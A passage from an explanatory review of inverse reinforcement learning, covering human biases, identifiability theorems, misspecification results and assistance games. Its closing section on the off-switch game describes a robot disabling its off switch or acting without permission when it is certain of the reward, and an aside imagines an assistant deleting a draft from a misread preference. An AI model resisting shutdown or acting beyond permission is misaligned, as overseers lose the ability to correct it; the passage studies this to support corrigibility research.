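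In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with three possible goals. When it chose actively without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. When choosing actively, it often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated demonstrator then wandered evenly, which showed that none of the other squares was worth more than the rest. A human might look for a gap in the wall or give up.

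The theory also requires a demonstrator whose choices are random to a known degree. Someone who always takes the best action would behave identically after almost any small change in the reward, so nearly every environment would be uninformative by the learner's measure. Villin and colleagues suggest approximating such a person with a very low level of randomness, but this makes the constants in the guarantee large. Repeated IRL can work with perfect demonstrators because the learner adds known bonuses to the task until the person chooses differently.

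### Acting on a reward that is still uncertain

If no more environments are available, the machine has to act on the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that still fits the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many methods pick one reward from this set, which works only if they happen to pick a good one. A more cautious approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set, but this is generally hard to compute and can be too conservative. A compromise is to minimise the average loss over the set.

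Both the cautious method and the average need a limit on how large rewards can be. The shortcut along the river saves 0.1 points but carries a 1% chance of slipping in, and the person's behaviour shows only that the penalty for falling in is at least 1 point. If the designer caps the penalty at 15, the shortcut has the smaller worst-case loss, and also the smaller average loss if all penalties up to the cap are equally likely. If the designer caps it at 100, both methods avoid the shortcut. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether the methods take the shortcut depends on the designer's choice of cap.

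Treating all rewards within the limits as equally likely also makes some behaviours more likely than others before the learner has seen any. In the home-and-café example, suppose the reward for each of the four combinations of place and choice is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The learner then starts with a 34% chance that the person always goes to the café, 34% that they always go home, 29% that they alternate and only 3% that they stay wherever they are. Lazzati and Metelli call such a prior biased, and replace it with priors that make every behaviour equally likely. They derive a formula for the reward centroid, which is the average of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. A machine that plans with this one reward also minimises the average loss.

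An average of the candidate reward functions may not match anyone's actual preferences. Suppose a person always goes to a café that has both good coffee and good company, and the machine can't tell which attracts them. The café closes, and the alternatives are a quiet coffee shop (10 for coffee, 0 for company), a social club (0 for coffee, 10 for company) and a diner (6 for each). If the average gives the two motives equal weight, the machine picks the diner, which is not the person's first choice under either motive. The diner is a reasonable hedge for an afternoon out, but the machine should detect that it is hedging and ask the person what they prefer.

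Other methods assume that the reward has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* searches for the reward with the fewest switches. The search is exact when the learner knows the policy, but with limited data it finds too few switches, so a person who changed their mind five times could appear to have done so only once. In simulations with five true switches, it found an average of 1.1 from 200,000 recorded trajectories and 3.5 from a million, and needed eight million to find all five every time.

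The same paper also tests a low-rank assumption, under which the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few features that the learner has to discover. In a gridworld where the agent's interest shifted between home and water, the learned rewards transferred almost perfectly to a grid with new barriers and fairly well to one with sticky squares. But the learner had the exact policy, and the low-rank assumption was true because the actual reward consisted of two features.

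Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a low-rank assumption across people instead of across time. They pool data from several agents with different rewards in one environment, so an agent need not visit every state as long as others do. They prove guarantees for recovering rewards and for acting in new environments, and their experiments show smaller losses after transfer than rival methods. For someone with unusual values, though, the method relies on a mixture of other people's preferences wherever that person has left no evidence.

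### Can people supply the environments?

Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory that can change an object's friction, or a driving simulator that can change the road. Nobody can rearrange a person's life in this way to find out what they value. Ordinary life provides some variation, as when a café closes or someone moves to another city, but the learner must know the transition probabilities before and after the change. Many everyday changes are also more like the café button that fails one time in a hundred than like the swapped wires.

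The choices that matter most for alignment are also rare, and some have never arisen. Economists do predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has experienced. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little. The researchers inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. The prediction is plausible because a tax changes prices, and people had already shown how they respond to the cost of a car. We have no similar common unit for comparing everyday choices with a decision about, say, how much control to give a machine in an emergency. A simulator could stage the emergency, but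 the participants would know that nobody could get hurt, so they might choose differently than they would in a real one.

All the results for several environments also assume that the reward is the same in each. In the café example, the learner attributed the fall from 90% to 75% entirely to the shorter outings, and concluded that the person likes being at the café. But the person could have made the same choices purely out of habit, if the habit weakened because the uncertain outings made them anxious. The equations would still have a solution and the rank test would still pass, so nothing in the data would show that the learner was wrong about the person's motive.

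## What can be inferred when people do not act optimally?

Habit can mislead a learner even in a single environment. Take someone who prefers the café and chooses it 90% of the time when they stop to think. Two times out of three they don't stop to think, and habit takes them home, so they choose the café only 30% of the time. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with a rationality of 1 then infers

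r_café − r_home = ln(0.3 / 0.7) / 0.9 = −0.94

The true gap is 2.44, so the learner has the wrong sign, and more data only make it more certain. If 30 of 100 choices are for the café, those choices are about 3,700 times as likely under a gap of −0.94 as under a gap of zero, and they are less likely under any positive gap than under zero.

Random errors do much less damage than habit, because habit pushes the person the same way every time. Another person with the same preference tosses a coin for half their choices and picks the café 90% of the time for the rest. They choose it 70% of the time overall, and the learner infers a gap of +0.94. This is too small but has the right sign, and the sign would stay right unless the coin decided every choice. Both cases are misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes people choose and how they do choose.

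The learner needs to know how strong the person's habit is, as well as that it exists. If habit decides a share h of the choices, and the person picks the café with probability q in the rest, the learner can infer from the record only that (1 − h)q = 0.3. If h is two-thirds, q is 0.9 and the gap is 2.44. If h is 0.5, the gap is 0.45, and if h is 0.4, it is zero. All of these fit the record equally well.

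### How a learner misreads people

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a learner can get wrong about a person: what they can do, what they know and what they are working towards.

If the learner wrongly thinks that someone could take an action, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it. For example, a person who takes the bus because they can't drive would appear to strongly prefer the bus. With video, the learner must also decide what counts as an action. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in video has an answer to that question built in, and IRL can't correct it, because the learner never observes the mental processes that led to the blow.

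A learner can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the closing time infers that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys doing so.

Long-term plans are hard to recognise because the goal may lie outside the record. An online service may record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that follows. Even a complete record may not reveal the goal. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about the plan could predict fewer. The first model's mistake becomes obvious only when a short cut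 appears and the person takes it.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Since finishing later is slightly worse, a rational person would do it on the first day or never. One learner modelled Alice as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to Alice than the effort. When Alice then finished the paper, the learner attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate returned almost to its starting point.

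The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of something falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. If a delay of k days divides value by 1 + k, work that feels like a loss of 1 today feels like a loss of only 0.5 if put off until tomorrow, so each day Alice would rather wait. On the last day she can't wait any longer. A reward of 3 that arrives the next day then feels like 1.5, which outweighs the loss of 1, so she does the work. This learner estimated the reward, the noise and the discounting together, and never became confident that Alice didn't care.

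The learner succeeded because the right bias was among its options. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work. A learner that wrongly assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

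Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his choices in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Most people would still say that Bob may be addicted and not value smoking at all. They are relying on knowledge about addiction that the learner could not get by observing more of Bob's choices.

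### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this kind of doubt in a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. In the café example, the planner is the Boltzmann rule combined with a habit that decides two choices out of three. The learner observes only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

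They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always follows the policy. Here are five explanations of someone who always goes to the café:

| How the person plans | The person's reward |
|---|---|
| Goes to the café whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for choosing the café, 0 for choosing home |
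| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for choosing the café, 0 for choosing home |
| Plans perfectly | Likes the café |
| Plans as badly as possible | Hates the café |

The top three pairs are degenerate, and similar ones exist for every policy. The last is the ordinary explanation with the signs of both the planner and the reward reversed.

Observing a person in more environments often reduces the ambiguity about their reward if they are rational, but it need not if they may act suboptimally. The theorem already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce any behaviour in a new environment too.

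A machine that knows nothing about the reward also can't rule out high regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Let R be a reward under which the best and worst policies differ by the largest possible amount, M. If a policy falls short of the best by some amount under R, it falls short by M minus that amount under −R, because negating the reward swaps the best and worst policies. The two losses add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

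In the home-and-café example, with γ = 0.9 and every choice worth between −1 and 1, M is 20 points. A machine that chooses a place by a single coin toss and stays there forever has an expected loss of 10 points under either R or −R, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss over all rewards. This worst-case bound doesn't give the probability that the person has the worst-case reward, however, and people's behaviour is rarely as ambiguous as the theorem allows.

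### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether choosing the simplest planner-reward pair would work in the same way. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

Applying a pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so the program for any pair that fits a policy can't be much shorter than the program for the policy alone. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For instance, a planner that goes to the café whatever the reward is needs only a reward of zero to complete the pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so the negated pair is about as simple as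 the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that any explanation people would accept is much more complex, because it has to include the exact size of each bias. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation also depends on judgements that can't be determined from behaviour. American and Indian participants explained the same actions in different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

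If this is right, preferring simplicity is harmful. A standard version halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the acceptable pair needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, so no observation can change that ratio.

The claim that the degenerate and negated pairs are simple depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit this claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they use, such as reversing a sign or picking the highest-scoring action, need only short programs. Ordinary languages meet this condition, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The regret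 bound and the theorem that any reward fits some planner do not depend on the language, because neither involves programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the acceptable explanation is complex, citing the evidence on biases and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for telling preferences from mistakes. This evidence is suggestive, but someone might still find such a rule. Even without the conjecture, the learner has no basis for choosing the true reward over its negative, since neither is guaranteed to have the shorter program.

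Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex doesn't exclude degenerate explanations either, because an explanation can meet that requirement by combining two degenerate ones, each covering half of the states.

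### Which errors are harmless?

In practice, IRL always uses a model of how people choose, so it matters how wrong that model can be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. It considers two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

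| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
| People follow the Boltzmann rule | Any, provided that people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong value for the rationality |
| People follow the maximum causal entropy rule | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

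A Boltzmann learner finds the right policy for the person who tosses a coin for half their choices, because that person still takes the best action most often. The guarantee fails for the person with the habit, who does not. If the learner assumes the wrong value for the person's rationality, only the scale of the inferred reward changes.

None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct values would give similar policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this is not guaranteed in general. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards score about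 0.5. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

The cause is potential shaping at the wrong discount factor. Suppose that on the walk to the office, the person's true discount factor is 0.91 but the learner assumes 0.9. Going by the café is best at either value. The learner might infer a reward that adds 90 points for moving to the café and subtracts 100 for moving on from there to the office. This reward fits the person's behaviour because the two changes cancel at 0.9 (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0). If someone later corrects the discount factor to 0.91, the changes add up to −1 (90 − 0.91 × 100). The detour then appears to be worth 8.7 instead of its true 9.7, so the machine takes the direct route, which is worth 9.1.

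An error of 0.01 reversed the choice only because the shaping was enormous. If the designer knows that no single move is worth more than 20 points either way, shaping can take at most 0.2 points from the detour, which is too little to reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove such counterexamples. The designer must then be sure that the restriction doesn't also exclude the true reward.

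The example for transition probabilities is a grid with slippery ground, where someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. If a person loses 1 point for moving straight right and gains 2 for moving along either of those diagonals, with the opposite scores for moves to the left, then trying to go right earns 1 point on average, so the person keeps doing it. A learner that models the ground as firm infers that the person likes moving straight right, but on firm ground the person would go left.

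Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward. If the café is worth 1.01 and home 1.00, a Boltzmann-rational person with a rationality of 1 chooses the café 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% if the values are swapped. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The reversal is the largest possible error on their scale, even though the person is nearly indifferent and acting on the reversed reward would lose only 0.01 per step.

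These theorems all concern the worst case, so a single pair of badly matched rewards is enough to break a guarantee. They don't show how large the error would be for a typical person, though Skalse and Abate suggest a probabilistic version of the analysis that could.

### Adding assumptions about people

These objections differ in strength. The theorem that any reward fits some planner holds however much data or computing power a learner has, but it applies only to a learner that assumes nothing about how people plan. The argument about simplicity is weaker because it depends on the choice of language and on a conjecture. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out guarantees that cover every possible reward, but not useful inference about the rewards people are likely to have. Most of Steinhardt and Evans's examples are warnings about particular assumptions, and a better model or a fuller record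 would solve the problems they describe. The exception is Bob, whose behaviour fits both explanations in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

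The way a person reaches a decision may be evidence of what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this situation one reward is the negative of the other, but both lead her to call. If we could see that her decision used the probabilities of the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. To see this in a human brain, we would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

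Another possible assumption is that people's choices are closer to their values when they have thought longer, consulted experts or tried out the options. Steinhardt and Evans mention this as a way to handle cases like Bob's, but say it is still difficult to turn into a safe and practical algorithm.

### Learning the biases from data

A learner can measure a person's biases on tasks where it already knows what the person wants, then correct for those biases on other tasks. Suppose the café pays every visitor £100 for a week, and the person with the habit still goes only one time in three. The learner can conclude that habit decides the other two-thirds of the choices. It then divides the 30% in the ordinary record by one-third to get 90%, and recovers the true gap of 2.44. This works only if the person wants the money and the habit is as strong when £100 is on offer as on any other day.

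Shah and colleagues tested this approach in simulated navigation tasks. Some of their biased agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks and some could plan only a few steps ahead. The learner used a neural network as its model of the planner. It trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in other tasks until the predicted behaviour matched the agent's. In a second version, the learner knew no rewards and started by assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Without that assumption, it couldn't have told someone pursuing a goal from someone trying to avoid it and doing so as badly as possible.

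Learning the planner could give better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle way between relying purely on data and relying on known human biases. Better networks than those of 2019 could change the balance, but they would not remove the need for known rewards or near-optimal behaviour.

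A known bias can even make a person's rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks heading for the larger one. A learner that knows about the optimism therefore learns more from the optimist than from the rational person.

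People's biases may also fade with practice. Most work on human error assumes that the person's policy stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. Earlier work on people who learn with a robot's help studied only how to assist them, and assumed that they were noisily optimal or always chose what had worked best so far. The newer paper makes weaker assumptions and also studies how to infer the person's reward.

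### Limiting how bad the mistakes are

The learner may not need to know what kind of mistakes people make if it knows how much reward they lose by making them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines records from several imperfect people who share the same goal. Someone declares an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through poor choices. The learner then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

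Suppose either the café or home is worth 1 more than the other, but we don't know which. The person with the habit goes home 70% of the time, so they lose an average of 0.7 per choice if they prefer the café and 0.3 if they prefer home. Both losses are within their declared limit of 0.8, so they could prefer either. A second person with the same preference chooses the café 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.2. Both must prefer the café, because the second person would lose an average of 0.9 per choice if they preferred home.

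Kim and colleagues prove that new demonstrators never enlarge the set of possible rewards, as long as the limits are correct. If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to ideal behaviour and their limits are small, ideal behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward that remains. A second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough and some of the declared limits are nearly exact. They also construct cases where maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error however good the data become, while their own method's error shrinks towards zero.

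This approach can fail if the declared limit is wrong. If someone believes the person with the habit is fairly sensible and sets the limit at 0.4, the learner rejects the true preference, which implies a loss of 0.7, and keeps the false one. A company might estimate the limit for trained operators by testing them on tasks with known scores. But setting a limit on how much people lose through mistakes in their lives as a whole already requires some idea of what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the limit is a normative assumption, though a weaker one than a full model of how people choose.

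### Separating preferences from beliefs

A person's choices also depend on what they believe. On the walk to the office, let b be the walker's estimate of the chance that the café is open, and let coffee be worth c. With the office worth 10, the detour looks best to the walker when 0.9bc + 8.1 is at least 9, or equivalently when

bc ≥ 1

The detour is therefore evidence only about the product of belief and preference. Someone who is sure that the café is open may value coffee at 1, while someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is open must value coffee at 10 or more. Rawat and Rust describe both IRL and its counterpart in economics as inferring the preferences of people who maximise expected reward given their beliefs, so a wrong assumption about b leads to a wrong estimate of c.

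Other evidence can distinguish between these explanations. If the walker reads and believes a notice that the café will open on half of all mornings, and still takes the detour, coffee must be worth at least 2. The learner can also infer beliefs and preferences together from a limited set of possibilities. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, estimating people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. As with Alice's paper, the answer can be right only if the set includes something close to the truth.

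The person may also have known something that the record leaves out. A doctor's choice of treatment can seem poor from the record because nobody wrote down how ill the patient looked. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, and the designer should be wary of a reward that treats those actions as mistakes or odd preferences. But the calculation can't show that the doctor had extra information, since a small change could also make a real mistake appear optimal.

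A perfectly rational person with accurate beliefs about the world can still be unsure what they value. A shopper might think there is a 20% chance that the welfare of hens matters a great deal, which would make a box of free-range eggs worth 10 points more than a box from caged hens, and an 80% chance that it makes no difference. The expected benefit is 2 points, so the shopper buys free-range eggs whenever they cost less than 2 points extra. Someone certain that the benefit is exactly 2 points would make the same choices. A learner can find this value of 2 by varying the price, but the right value for the uncertain shopper is either 10 or 0.

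The difference becomes important once new evidence or a good argument settles whether hens' welfare matters. The shopper will then pay 5 points extra if it does, and not even 1 if it doesn't. A machine that has stored the benefit as 2 gets both cases wrong, because that single number doesn't represent the shopper's doubt.

The learner could detect the shopper's doubt by watching whether the shopper tries to resolve it. When free-range eggs cost 1 point extra, buying them without knowing whether hens' welfare matters gives an expected gain of 1. Finding out first, and buying only if it does, gives 0.2 × 9, or 1.8. The uncertain shopper would therefore give up as much as 0.8 points to learn the answer, while the certain one would give up nothing. This willingness to give up points reveals that the shopper is unsure, but not which answer is correct.

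## Is watching enough, or must the person and the machine cooperate?

The methods so far assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone who shares a kitchen with a robot usually wants it to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two gaps in plain IRL that matter here. The first, mentioned earlier, is that the robot may learn to seek coffee for itself when it should help the person get coffee. Giving the robot a fixed objective of serving the person closes that gap.

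The other gap, which is harder to close, is that standard IRL doesn't account for teaching or asking questions, because it treats every action as an attempt to get the task done. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the heating plate. A good teacher would stop to explain both, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

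### A game with one shared reward

An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative IRL, has two players, a human and a robot. Its formal definition has these parts:

- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
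- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameter
- a discount factor γ

The initial state s₀ and the reward parameters θ are drawn from a distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward, but the robot can't see the reward. Because they share it, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate reward for either.

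A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. General algorithms for finding this pair take doubly exponential time in cooperative games where each player has private information. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human an instruction for every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. To act optimally, the robot needs only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the full history.

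With three human actions and ten possible rewards, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to instruct the human at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant, and it also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. Even so, the solution describes what two players could achieve if they agreed on a plan in advance, and nobody can program the human to follow one.

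### When an expert is a poor teacher

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person's reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. An IRL robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the reward for their own work is 1, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The reward from the person's work falls by 0.02, while the reward from the robot's work rises by 4.1.

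Two staples lead to a total reward of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5, so an expert demonstration can be the wrong choice even when the robot expects one. The benefit in this game is small, since the total averaged over all values of θ rises only from 69 to about 69.3.

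Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. The reward was a weighted sum of three or ten features, each centred on a known location. The expert maximised reward during the demonstration, which in one example meant going straight to the best area and staying there. The robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive demonstrator instead chose the path τ that maximised

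φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with earning reward. In the same example, this demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the truth.

The experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 random rewards for each number of features, with the robot using maximum entropy IRL throughout. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret, more accurate rewards and better predictions of behaviour, with F > 962 and p < 0.0001 on every measure. These statistics show that the advantage was consistent, but they don't measure its size. The robot did best when it expected the demonstrator to be moderately rational. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it expected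 perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same path.

The demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot would interpret each path. A real person would have to guess.

### Settling the goal with one action

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which teaching does not reduce the reward and a single action can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and one block already stands on top of another. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each mistake.

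Someone who wants the wide shape has to place their block at the side. For someone who wants the tall shape, either position works, so a standard IRL robot assumes that they choose each half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot gives to the wide shape beforehand. After it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises this to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this the inference ceiling of inverse optimal control, because assuming the person is more rational can't raise the probability further. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape can't prevent this, since placing their own block on top would also be wrong. The same happens whenever b is below one third.

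The ceiling disappears if the person takes the robot's reaction into account and the robot expects them to. Someone who wants the tall shape should now place their block on top, so that the robot can rule out the wide shape and finish at the side. A block at the side would leave the robot unsure, and it might add another block there. With b = 0.2 and a Boltzmann-rational robot whose rationality is 1, this person can expect 1.76 points from placing their block on top and 1.32 from the side. Someone who wants the wide shape can expect −0.24 from the top and 0.68 from the side. Each goal now has a different best action, so a robot that expects this reasoning can treat a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, however unlikely that shape seemed before.

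Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if each goal has signalling actions that it shares with no other goal, and the pair can still get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They prove that in these games, one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies for the whole game, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. A computer can check whether a game is action-separable about as quickly as it could solve the task with a known goal. The office supplies game isn't action-separable because three actions can't signal infinitely many values of θ.

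This solution depends on the person reasoning as the robot expects. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, and those who want the tall one choose between the two positions at random. The standard robot builds the wrong shape for the 20%, while the robot that expects teaching gets it wrong for half of the other 80%, or 40% of all users. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of concern, but reply that their robot still gives people more control because a person can always convey either goal. That is a good argument for someone who has learned the convention, but not for a first-time user. The paper's tests involved no human participants.

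Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of such a mismatch in a task where a robot helps a person find the best of several options. The two can learn optimally if the person uses their actions purely as a code, but if the robot decodes the actions differently, there is no limit to how badly they can do.

### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction

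A person can't persuade the standard block-building robot to stop building the wrong shape. A more serious version of this problem is a machine that disables its own off switch because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show how the machine's uncertainty about the reward can remove this incentive.

Their robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. A rational person who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so the three choices are worth

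acting: E[U]

switching off: 0

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person will block the action if it is harmful. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

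The incentive to wait shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. When e is above one third, this is less than 4, so the robot does better by acting without permission. Sometimes it should do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But every adult can make mistakes too, so a robot that is completely certain of the reward has no reason to defer to any of them.

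Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that knows nothing about the person's preferences can't pick a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They also point out that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot had another way to learn U, it might disable the switch, learn U that way and then decide for itself.

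### When the machine has the wrong model

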